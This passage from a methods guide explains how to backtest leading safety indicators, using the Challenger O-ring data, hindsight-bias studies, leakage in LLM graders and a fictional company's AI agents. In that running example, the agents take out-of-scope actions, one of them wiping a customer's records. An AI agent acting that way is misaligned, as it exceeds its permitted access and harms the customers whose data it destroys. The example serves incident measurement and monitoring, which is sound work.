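Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leaked outcomes fails. This check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Four of five leading models looked contaminated on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, probably because models know more about the period just before the cutoff and that knowledge becomes outdated. Testers cannot distinguish this effect from leaked outcomes using scores alone, so they need an outside reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the events.

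The simplest such model is one released before the incident. Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on the stated training cutoff, which developers publish as guidance for users, and recommend the release date as the safe limit. An older grader may be less accurate, so the tester should check it against human judgement on a sample of transcripts.

A model that doesn't know the outcome can still find it by searching the web. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One was a 2016 article about missiles with a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. On the questions with such pages, a model scored 0.24 when given pages that didn't reveal the answer and about 0.11 when given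 the pages that revealed the most. Tao and colleagues repeated their own saved searches after the answers were known. With the search service Exa, the date-filtered results virtually stated the outcome for 92% of the 60 questions.

More careful filtering reduces the problem. *OracleProto* (2026) reports leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates a rate of about 1.65% and concludes that leaks did not materially affect its scores. But a forecaster may read many results per question. If leaks were independent, 100 results at the 1.37% rate would have a 75% chance of including at least one leak. There is rarely a good reason to allow searches when grading transcripts.

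The transcripts themselves can reveal the outcome. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) compared language models that gathered medical evidence step by step with the same models reviewing the complete case with the diagnosis removed. At one stage of the comparison, accuracy was 33.1% step by step and 73.5% in retrospect. A grader that reads a session to the end will likewise find early signs that it would have missed in real time. It should therefore see only the part of the session that existed when staff would have compiled the indicator reading.

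Hints from the tester also affect the result. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge checked that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but a false note from an earlier "expert" screening led it to fail the work, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of seeing earlier scores in the case it tested.

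The tester should therefore mix transcripts from before incidents with those from quiet periods, remove dates and customer names, and leave out any earlier flags. Asking the grader about the incident without showing it anything also helps reveal what it already knows. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that a model given no documents correctly gave a 97% probability that Amazon's capital spending rose in the third quarter of 2020. A confident answer like that disqualifies the grader for that event. A vague answer is weaker evidence that the grader knows nothing about the event, since even slight knowledge can strongly affect its grades.

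### When the readings cannot be recovered

When the data an indicator needs were never collected, a proxy or a replay can replace the missing readings, though the result is somewhat less certain.

| Source of the reading | What a good result supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Records that existed at the time | The indicator would have fired | Gaps in the records |
| Proxy from other surviving logs | A related quantity moved | How closely the two agree |
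| Replay of old inputs | The system tended to behave this way | Whether it did so that week |
| None | Nothing in either direction | |

A proxy is a different quantity that the surviving records do contain. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found traces of past agent activity in the public records of two web services that the agents had used to send requests. These traces can show that agent activity occurred, but they leave out agents that used other routes, and there is no count of sessions, so a rate can't be calculated.

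The fictional company might use "access denied" errors on its file server as a proxy for out-of-scope actions. It can check the proxy against the indicator in recent weeks for which it has data on both. Suppose that in 50 weeks the indicator fired 10 times, and the proxy fired in 6 of those weeks and in 4 others. The two agree in 42 weeks, or 84%, but in 36 of those weeks neither fired. The proxy missed 4 of the indicator's 10 firings, so if the proxy did not fire before an old event, that is only weak evidence that the indicator would not have fired.

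In a replay, the tester runs the old inputs through the old model again, with the old prompt and tools, and computes the indicator from the new outputs. Each input needs many runs because a model's answers vary. If an agent goes out of scope in 3 of 20 runs, the tester can estimate that it does so about 15% of the time, but can't tell whether it did so in the original session. Websites and files may have changed since then, and the agent will react to the new versions. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, a replay on its successor can't show what the indicator would have been at the time.

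When neither option is possible for an event, the tester should mark that event "cannot be tested" and keep it on the list. Readers can then see that the indicator's hit rate of 5 out of 7 came from a list of ten. If no event has usable records, the indicator has neither passed nor failed, and the company should start saving the data the indicator needs, with the date of every change, before the next incident.

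## Comparing the time before accidents with quiet periods

Reconstructed readings from before accidents mean little unless they are compared with readings from quiet periods. Engineers and managers did not make this comparison on the evening before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, although their organisations held the readings from quiet periods.

### The flights missing from the Challenger graph

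Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the shuttle's two booster rockets. After a launch, the boosters parachuted into the ocean, and engineers inspected the rings for erosion and signs that hot gas had leaked past them. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 31°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time, and they discussed this with their managers and NASA in a teleconference.

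The introduction to a 1989 article by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, describes the graph that the participants discussed. Each point was a flight with damaged O-rings, plotted by joint temperature at launch. The seven points formed a rough U, with the most damage on the coldest flight and the next most on the warmest, and the participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature.

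Montana State University's *Challenger Shuttle O-Ring Data* reproduces the article's table of all 23 flights with usable records. Sorted by temperature, the flights fall into two clear groups:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had nothing to do with damage, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.4%. A course exercise at Montana State University fits a line to the seven damaged flights alone and finds no significant effect of temperature (p = 0.57). One at BYU-Idaho models the probability of damage using both damaged and undamaged flights and finds a significant effect (p = 0.03). In that model, each 1°F drop raises the odds of damage by about 26%, and the probability of damage rises from about 9% at 75°F to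 94% at 53°F.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident made the same comparison in 1986 but counted three damaged flights out of 20 at 66°F or above, instead of three out of 19. The extra flight is probably one whose boosters sank, which Stanford University mentions in its notes on the data. Nobody could inspect its O-rings, so it should not be counted as either damaged or undamaged. The difference is trivial here, but counting every unexamined period as quiet makes the false-alarm rate look more certain than it is.

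Dixon's *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster* reports that nobody at the meeting asked for the temperatures of the undamaged flights, and argues that the data were available. He and others conclude that a proper graph would have stopped the launch. This conclusion is harder to establish, because the participants also disagreed about the burden of proof. NASA staff pointed out that the engineers had no data below 53°F and so could not show that a colder launch was unsafe.

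The shuttle flight record stopped at 53°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step from there to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* put the probability of erosion at 31°F at 95% for each joint, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%. The flight record therefore supported the claim that colder is worse much better than it supported any particular probability. But the lack of data was a poor reason to launch, because there had been no uneventful flights at such temperatures to suggest that it was safe.

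The safe flights also misled people. The commission found that managers came to accept erosion as a normal risk because all seven damaged flights returned. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this a kind of Russian roulette. A tester's results depend on the choice of reference event. A warning for joints below 65°F fires four times in the 23 flights, and all four warnings are correct if the reference event is damage to an O-ring. If it is the loss of a shuttle, all four are wrong because all 23 flights are quiet.

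### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and likelihood ratio

Three measures summarise such a comparison: the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the fictional company runs its AI agents separately for each of 24 customers. Over a year, that makes 1,248 weeks of operation, during which 12 incidents occurred. Reconstructing a reading takes time, so the tester computes the indicator only for the week before each incident and for 200 quiet weeks chosen at random.

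| | Before an incident | Quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator fired | 9 | 20 |
| Indicator stayed silent | 3 | 180 |
| Total | 12 | 200 |

The indicator fires in the week before 9 of 12 incidents, a hit rate of 75%, and in 20 of 200 quiet weeks, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The likelihood ratio is 7.5, so the indicator is 7.5 times as likely to fire in the week before an incident as in a quiet week.

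With only 12 incidents, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 43% to 95%. The interval for the false-alarm rate is much narrower, about 6% to 15%, and the interval for the ratio of the two rates is roughly 4 to 13. More quiet weeks would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the hit rate comes from the small number of incidents. The intervals also assume that the weeks are independent. If the 20 false alarms came from four bad spells of five weeks each, the evidence is closer to four false alarms than 20, and the true uncertainty is larger.

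The indicator fired 29 times in the sample, and 9 of those firings (31%) preceded an incident. It would be a serious mistake to tell staff that a firing means a 31% chance of an incident. The tester included every incident but only 200 of more than 1,200 quiet weeks, so incidents are far more common in the sample than in the company's operations. In reality about 1% of weeks precede an incident. The likelihood ratio shows how to correct for this:

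odds after a firing = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 7.5 gives odds of 7.5 to 99, or a probability of about 7%. The same calculation in whole weeks may be easier to check:

| Out of 10,000 weeks | Indicator fires | Indicator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 precede an incident | 75 | 25 |
| 9,900 are quiet | 990 | 8,910 |

Of the 1,065 firings, 75 precede an incident, so staff would investigate about 13 false alarms for every real one. That is acceptable if each investigation takes an hour, but probably not if each firing shuts the agents down for a day. When the indicator doesn't fire, the probability of an incident falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

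Even if an indicator's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the chance that an incident follows a firing depends on how common incidents are. If another company with the same indicator had incidents after 10% of its weeks, a firing there would mean a 45% chance of one. The ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate is therefore better to report than the share of firings that proved right in the sample.

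In the Challenger data, a joint temperature below 65°F has a hit rate of 4 out of 7 (57%) as a warning of O-ring damage and a false-alarm rate of 0 out of 16, so the ratio of the two is infinite. That ratio is not credible, because with only 16 undamaged flights, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21% is still plausible, which would give a ratio of only about 3. A common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four cells, which gives a ratio of about 19. The 65°F threshold also makes the indicator look better than it may be, because it falls in a chance gap in the data between 63°F and 66°F.

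### Foam strikes before Columbia

Foam struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. One of those strikes preceded the loss of Columbia in 2003, so foam strikes have a hit rate of 1 out of 1. They also occurred on 64 of the other 78 missions, a false-alarm rate of 82%. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2, and it can't be higher with that false-alarm rate because a hit rate cannot exceed 100%. Learning that foam had struck would have raised the probability of losing the shuttle from 1 in 79 to 1 in 65.

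A narrower indicator could in principle have done better. Suppose it fired only when a large piece came from one particular part of the tank, and that this happened on Columbia's last flight and on 6 of the other 78 missions (an invented figure). The false-alarm rate would fall to 8%, and the ratio could be as high as 13. But with only one accident, the hit rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Even if this kind of strike were irrelevant, there would be a 9% chance that the lost mission was among the seven that had it. Somebody who defines the indicator after the accident also already knows which part to pick. The case for the narrower indicator would rest on physics, such as tests of how hard a piece that size hits the wing. The flight record could show only that the indicator did not fire constantly.

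### Lead time and the length of the window

A useful warning must also come early enough to act on. A foam strike happens after launch, when it is too late to cancel the flight. The forecast temperature of Challenger's joints was available the evening before launch, when the flight could still have been postponed.

Suppose the company's nine hits came 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 days before the incidents, a median of three days. If staff need three days to investigate and restrict the agents, the three hits with shorter lead times came too late. The hit rate for usable warnings is then 6 out of 12, and the likelihood ratio drops from 7.5 to 5. The tester should measure lead time from the moment staff would have seen the reading.

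A tester who counts firings from further back, to get longer lead times, raises the hit rate even when the indicator is worthless. An indicator that fires at random in 10% of weeks has a 10% chance of firing in the week before an incident, a 34% chance of firing at least once in the four weeks before, and a 75% chance in the 13 weeks before, the same as the hit rate in the company's test. For a fair comparison, the tester must apply the same rule to quiet periods. The random indicator also fires at least once in 75% of 13-week quiet periods, so the ratio is 1, as it should be for a worthless indicator.

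Some firings will also fall just outside the window. If the window is one week and the indicator fires three weeks before an incident, the firing counts as a false alarm under the strict rule, though it may have detected the start of the problem. The tester can leave such weeks out of the quiet sample or report them separately, as long as they choose the rule before anyone sees the readings.

The best period length depends on how long a measurement stays relevant. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) studied this in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, using data from a large chemical manufacturer. The company had surveyed its safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much priority safety has at their workplace. The single survey received 7,467 responses from 42 sites in 12 countries. The researchers linked the results to more than 14,000 incident records from the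 two years before and the two years after. They computed each site's incident rate over the first month after the survey, then over the first two months, the first three and so on, separately for four levels of severity.

Safety climate predicted incidents at every level of severity, but it predicted the more severe ones for only about three months. The link with severe incidents disappeared over a full year, so a company that tested its survey against yearly counts, as is usual, would have concluded that the survey did not predict severe incidents.

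The three-month estimate comes from 42 sites of one company, and Bergman and colleagues tried many overlapping windows, so the exact point at which the link vanished could be partly due to chance. The broader pattern has some independent support from a meta-analysis they cite, in which the link between an organisation's safety climate and later injuries weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. The fictional company could choose two or three windows in advance, based on how quickly its agents and their settings change, and report the results for all of them.

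### Which quiet periods to compare with

The tester has several places to look for quiet periods, and each one controls for different things.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet weeks matched to the weeks before incidents | Workload, season, software version or whatever the tester matches on | Matching on something too close to the indicator removes the signal |
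| The same system earlier | Site, staff, equipment | Anything that drifts over time looks like a warning |
| Similar systems elsewhere | The calendar and any industry-wide changes | The other systems may differ in ways that affect the indicator |

Matching matters most when an outside factor affects both the indicator and the incidents. Suppose the company's indicator fires in 30% of busy weeks and 5% of slow ones, whether or not an incident follows. If a fifth of quiet weeks are busy, its false-alarm rate is 10%. If 10 of the 12 incidents followed busy weeks, its expected hit rate is 26%. The ratio of 2.6 arises only because busy weeks are more dangerous, which staff could tell from the order book, though it could be mistaken for modest evidence that the indicator works. Comparing busy weeks only with busy weeks, and slow weeks only with slow weeks, gives a ratio of 1.

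Matching can go too far and make a useful indicator look useless. Suppose an indicator counts out-of-scope actions, and those actions also cause "access denied" errors. If the tester picks quiet weeks with as many of these errors as the weeks before incidents, the indicator will be just as high in both.

The shuttle data include an outside factor to match on, the pressure used in leak tests. Technicians tested the joints with compressed air before each flight, and over time they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers suspected that high pressure blew holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through to the rings. Damage occurred on 1 of the 8 flights tested at lower pressures and 6 of the 15 tested at 200. All four cold flights were among those 15, so the leak test was a reasonable alternative explanation for what looked like an effect of cold.

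Comparing only flights with the same test pressure largely separates the effect of temperature from that of pressure. At 200 pounds per square inch, all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with 2 of the 11 warmer ones. When the National Academies fitted a model with both factors, temperature had a statistically significant effect on erosion and pressure did not, though a moderate effect of pressure would be hard to detect with 23 flights.

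Choosing only the clearest cases and the calmest quiet periods makes an indicator look better than it is. Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. A blood test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse on the people doctors need it for, who have vague symptoms and may or may not have the disease.

The company's 200 quiet weeks could hide such a split. For example, something odd, such as a faulty update or a burst of customer complaints, might have happened in 40 of them, and 14 of the 20 false alarms might have come in those weeks. Of the 12 incidents, 8 were clear cases of an agent exceeding its scope. The indicator fired before all 8 of these, but before only 1 of the 4 less clear ones.

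| Sample | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an incident after a firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 incidents, all 200 quiet weeks | 75% | 10% | 7.5 | 7% |
| All 12 incidents, 160 calm weeks | 75% | 3.75% | 20 | 17% |
| 8 clear incidents, 160 calm weeks | 100% | 3.75% | 27 | 21% |

The last column assumes, as before, that 1% of weeks precede an incident. Staff would most want help telling a harmless disturbance from a dangerous one in the unusual weeks, which a tester might drop to get a clean baseline. The indicator was fairly poor at this, firing in 35% of those weeks. Testers can avoid the problem by drawing the quiet weeks at random from all weeks that no incident followed, and can match on workload or software version afterwards.

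### Readings that rise because of an accident

The conditions an indicator measures can lead to an accident, but an accident can also change the indicator. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, tested both directions for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. They used mandatory reports from 24,910 American mines between 2006 and 2017. They paired each mine's record in one year with its record from the year before, so that injuries from an accident could not count as a warning of it. They also controlled for hours worked, because larger mines have higher counts on every measure.

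Each additional near miss in one year raised the odds of a fatal event in the next by 3%. The increase was 2% for each additional injury that led to lost working days and 4% for each additional less serious reportable injury. Permanently disabling injuries, the most severe non-fatal kind, had no significant effect, but there were only about 1,000 of them and the interval around the estimate was wide.

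These effects are statistically solid but too small to serve as an alarm. A fatal event occurred in roughly 1 in 400 mine-years, and ten extra near misses would raise that to about 1 in 300. The model compares mines with one another as well as with themselves in earlier years. A mine with bad ground may have many roof falls and a higher risk of deaths every year, so its count of near misses would identify it as dangerous without showing that an accident is getting closer. An inspector could use the count to decide which mines to visit, but it wouldn't give a mine manager a reason to stop work this month.

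In Yorio and colleagues' data, a fatal event raised the number of near misses reported the next year by 67% (95% interval 25% to 122%), but injuries did not rise significantly. If the mines had become more dangerous, injuries should have risen too. The more likely explanation is that people reported more after a death, though the data are not enough to confirm it.

The weeks after an accident make a bad comparison group. If the fictional company asks its staff to report every odd action after an incident, the indicator will go up for a while. Those weeks will count as false alarms if no second incident follows, or as a correct warning if one does, even though the first incident caused the rise. The simplest solution is to exclude a fixed period after each incident from both groups, and to report how the results change when it is included.

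### When the test uses a stand-in for the accident

Accidents are rare, so traffic researchers film drivers and count near-crashes, just as other testers count precursors. The National Academy of Engineering's committee notes that severe damage can make it difficult to work out what happened in an accident, and it believes that people can often analyse precursors more effectively.

Whether the result carries over to accidents also depends on the share of near misses that become accidents, which may change when the indicator fires. If near misses are three times as common after a firing and the same share become accidents as at other times, accidents are also three times as common. If the share halves because people are more careful after a firing, accidents are only 1.5 times as common. The share may also rise. For example, a driver looking at a phone may have more near-crashes and also brake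 too late in a larger share of them, in which case a study of near-crashes would understate the danger.

O-ring damage was a stand-in of this kind, and the National Academies divided the path to disaster into four steps. Hot gas had to erode the main ring in a joint, leak past it, erode the backup ring, and then leak past that too. Temperature strongly affected the first step. In the fitted model, the probability of erosion for each joint is about 1% at 75°F, 13% at 60°F and 95% at 31°F. Gas leaked past 29% of the eroded main rings, and temperature had no significant effect on this step. So at 31°F, the chance that a given joint would have both erosion and a leak past the main ring was 0.95 × 0.29, or about 28%.

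There were no data for the last step, because no backup ring had failed before Challenger, and the National Academies left the probability of that failure as an unknown. Thiokol's engineers had physical reasons to think that cold would make it more likely, since a cold ring is stiffer and takes longer to seal. If they were right, a test based on damage to the main rings would have understated how dangerous the cold was. Statistics can't fix this, but a tester can record which steps the stand-in covers and ask engineers whether the indicator would also affect the rest.

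### Tests on workplaces

There is a lot of evidence that leading indicators work in ordinary workplaces, but most of it is weak. One of the bigger tests, *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (2016), covered 261 contractors on oil and gas construction projects and more than 60,000 data points. It identified which measures of safety practice had predictive power, built a model from them, and compared each contractor's predicted injury rate with its actual one. The correlation was 0.73 for the rate of recordable injuries and 0.53 for a rate that reflects injury severity.

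The sample includes contractors with good safety records as well as bad ones, so the study does not look only at failures. After choosing the measures on one set of contractors, the researchers also applied the model to new contractors and found a good fit, a check that many such tests lack. Based on the squared correlations, the model accounts for about 53% of the variation between contractors in injuries in general and 28% in severity. That could help an oil company choose whom to hire, but it does not show that a contractor's indicators would rise in the weeks before a particular accident. Recordable injuries, many of them minor, are also another stand-in for the explosions and fires that the industry fears most.

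Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes*, searched for every study since 2010 that had compared leading indicators with injuries, accidents or similar outcomes at work. They examined 4,339 records and kept 48 studies, all but one of which reported a favourable effect. The reviewers found proper support for that claim in only 27, and none of those studies found an effect in all its analyses. For example, all 15 studies of a new guideline, tool or procedure reported an improvement, but only three gave a test of statistical significance.

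The reviewers rated seven of the 48 studies as having a low risk of bias, 27 moderate and 14 high. All were observational, so even a clear association might reflect something else about the companies, such as better management. Fourteen were case series or case studies, which usually have no comparison group. The studies also measured their outcomes so differently that the reviewers could not combine them into a single estimate.

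## Hindsight bias and indicators fitted to known accidents

People who test an indicator on past data usually know which periods ended in accidents, and this knowledge tends to make the warnings before an accident look clearer than they were. Even without this bias, a tester who tries enough indicators will find one that fits the known accidents by chance.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

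The standard experiment on hindsight bias comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Each of four other groups also read that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, so three of these groups read a false outcome. All the students then estimated from the description how probable each outcome had been.

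Fischhoff asked students to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes of a conflict between the British and the Gurkas. Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory and the Gurkas 21%. Those who had read that the British won put a British victory at 57%, and those who had read that the Gurkas won put a Gurka victory at 38%. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four events, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

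He then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In a third experiment, students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. People therefore overestimate both how much they would have foreseen and how much others did foresee.

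Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a web page that tracks replications, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. The wider literature is more consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.36 to 0.42). At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who do not. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, and called the effect small.

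Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so hindsight bias in a review of accident records may be below average. But a backtest can involve hundreds of judgments, and small biases add up if they are all in the same direction.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people rate someone's conduct, an effect called outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

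In a more recent study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch doctors the same four cases with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of the doctors who read no ending called the care adequate, compared with 88% after a good ending and 44% after a bad one. The bad ending also raised the doctors' estimate of how likely a bad outcome had been, from 15% to 32%. In a headache case where the care was excellent, the ending made no difference. This suggests that the bias distorts judgement most where the record leaves room for doubt, although one case is weak evidence.

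People can judge a decision partly by its outcome even when they know they should not. In the experiments of Baron and Hershey (1988), participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, yet they rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. Those the researchers asked agreed that they should not consider outcomes.

### Where the bias enters a backtest

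Hindsight bias can affect the test as soon as someone names the warning sign. Fischhoff also asked his students to rate the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale, and the ratings varied with the ending they had read. Students who did not know the ending rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.3, compared with 5.8 for those who had read of a British victory and 4.1 for those who had read of a Gurka victory.

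Lists of warning signs compiled after an event have the same weakness. Corcoran gives 18 precursors to the corrosion found in 2002 in the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse. Staff could have counted some of these at the time, such as clogged filters. Another is "time, temperature, and stress", which every reactor experiences. He marks two more as not directly knowable. A tester drawing indicators from this list would have to discard the entries that nobody could have measured and those that would give a constant warning.

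Next, someone has to interpret records that could mean more than one thing. An article on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient read the chest X-ray differently from those who do not. *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography* (Farquhar, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 123 health professionals reviewed 42 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour and judged them more pessimistically once they knew how the births had ended.

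Hindsight bias can make an indicator fire. Suppose the fictional company's agents run 50,000 sessions in a week, with 15 actions clearly out of scope and 20 borderline ones, such as opening a folder the customer had not mentioned. A reviewer who thinks the week was uneventful counts 5 of the borderline actions, for a total of 20, or 4 per 10,000 sessions. A reviewer who knows that an agent wiped a customer's records the following Tuesday counts 12 of them, for a total of 27, or 5.4 per 10,000. With a threshold of 5 per 10,000, the indicator fires only for the second reviewer, although both reviewed the same log.

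Hindsight can also make a warning seem earlier than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes an experiment in which people watched or read about an event and kept estimating how it would end. When they later tried to recall those estimates, they remembered the pattern well but placed each rise in their confidence too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so the experiment can't show by how many days a manager's memory might shift. But the result is a good reason to measure lead time from dated emails and logs rather than from interviews in which staff recall when they began to worry. The paper also reports that the bias grows with time after the event.

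The last judgment is that someone would have acted. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reconstructs how the signs of O-ring damage looked to the people who received them. Some signals were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it. Some were weak, because nobody at the time could connect them clearly to a danger. Others had become routine as the damage recurred. Anyone who now sorts the 23 flights by temperature sees them all at once, but engineers and managers saw them one at a time, in launch order, over nearly five years.

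Vaughan's account means that a tester cannot infer from a clear chart that the organisation would have responded to it. Some people could still have read the signs, since Thiokol's engineers did fear the cold.

Past responses to comparable alarms are a better guide to what staff would have done. If staff at the fictional company investigated 6 of the last 20 such alarms, their response rate is about 30%. An indicator that fired before 75% of incidents would then have led to an investigation before only about 22% of them, unless the alarms that preceded incidents looked more serious than the others.

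### Fifty useless indicators

Overfitting is a separate problem from hindsight bias because it does not depend on human judgment. A computer program that tested many indicators against known accidents and kept the best would overfit even without access to the accident reports.

Suppose the company has 50 candidate indicators, all useless, and each fires in a random 10% of weeks. The chance that a particular one fires in the week before both of two incidents is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance that all 50 fail to do so is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. So there is a 39% chance that at least one of them has a perfect record. In general, for *m* indicators and *n* incidents:

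chance of at least one perfect record = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ

*p* is the chance that one indicator scores a hit on one incident. It rises from 10% to 34% if a firing in any of the four weeks before the incident counts as a hit.

| What counts as a hit | 2 incidents | 3 incidents | 5 incidents | 7 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firing in the week before | 39% | 5% | 0.05% | Below 0.001% |
| A firing in any of the four weeks before | 99.8% | 87% | 21% | 3% |

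With three incidents and the four-week rule, the company should expect about two of its 50 useless indicators to have fired before every incident. It would need seven incidents to bring the chance that at least one of them would do so by luck below 5%.

Five quantities, each with five thresholds and two window lengths, already make 50 candidate indicators. Variations on the same quantity tend to fire together, so they offer fewer independent chances than 50 unrelated indicators would, and the true figures would be lower than those in the table. But an investigator who scrolls through hundreds of logs after an accident is running the same search without keeping count.

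Investors have the same problem when they test trading strategies on past prices. Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu analysed it in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), measuring each strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates. If a researcher has five years of data and tries about 45 independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, the best of them will on average show an annual ratio of 1, which looks respectable. They argue that nobody can judge a backtest without knowing how many versions the researcher tried. The same is true of safety indicators, and a company with three incidents has far less data than an investor with five years of prices.

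### Warnings, alternatives and a written plan

Warning testers about hindsight bias is not enough to prevent it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that such warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias. Guilbault and colleagues found as much hindsight bias in studies that tried to reduce it as in studies that did not.

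Roese and Vohs are more positive about one technique, "consider the opposite", in which people explain how events could have turned out otherwise. In one study, doctors considered several possible diagnoses of a case and then learned the correct one. Those asked to give a reason why each diagnosis might be correct showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The two reviews don't necessarily conflict, because Guilbault and colleagues averaged over many techniques, and one technique may work better than the rest.

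In a backtest, the tester can write down two reasons why the same reading might have preceded a week without an accident. Roese and Vohs advise listing no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect against hindsight bias either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people with more expertise, but Guilbault and colleagues, with a larger sample of studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relationship. Roese and Vohs think that expertise helps where people get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but accident investigators get very little feedback of this kind.

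Writing the test plan before seeing any readings prevents later adjustments without relying on anyone's self-control. Besides the definitions, the plan should state how many indicators the tester will try, counting every threshold and window separately, and what result would make the company drop the indicator. The plan can still reflect what its author already knew. If everyone at the company remembers that the worst incident followed a faulty software update, the plan will probably include a count of software updates from the start.

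### Blind raters

Hiding the outcome is the surest way to keep it from affecting a judgment. Farquhar and colleagues did this in New Zealand after a national committee reviewed the cases of babies born in 2010 and 2011 with a brain disorder that often results from a lack of oxygen. The committee found that staff had often misread heart-rate recordings or failed to act on them, but noted that its reviewers could not assess the recordings fairly because they knew how the births had ended.

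Farquhar and colleagues mixed recordings from 35 of the affected babies at random with recordings from 105 healthy ones. Each recording covered the second-to-last hour before birth, when staff could still have intervened. Five midwives and five obstetricians rated every recording. They received a brief clinical history but did not know the outcomes or that some of the babies had been harmed.

| Average of the ten raters | Affected babies | Healthy babies | Likelihood ratio |
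|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the recording abnormal | 75% | 33% | 2.3 |
| Recommended immediate action | 41% | 13% | 3.2 |

The blind ratings showed a weaker warning in the recordings than a reviewer who knew the outcomes might have reported. The raters saw something wrong in three-quarters of the affected babies' recordings, but also in a third of the healthy babies' recordings. They would have intervened at once for only two in five of the affected babies, with individual raters ranging from 23% to 57%. When they rated 30 recordings again a year later, they agreed with their own earlier verdict on whether a recording was abnormal between 63% and 93% of the time.

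The comparison probably still makes the recordings look better than they are, because the healthy babies were unusually clear cases, with top scores at birth and normal blood tests, and the raters worked online with no time limit.

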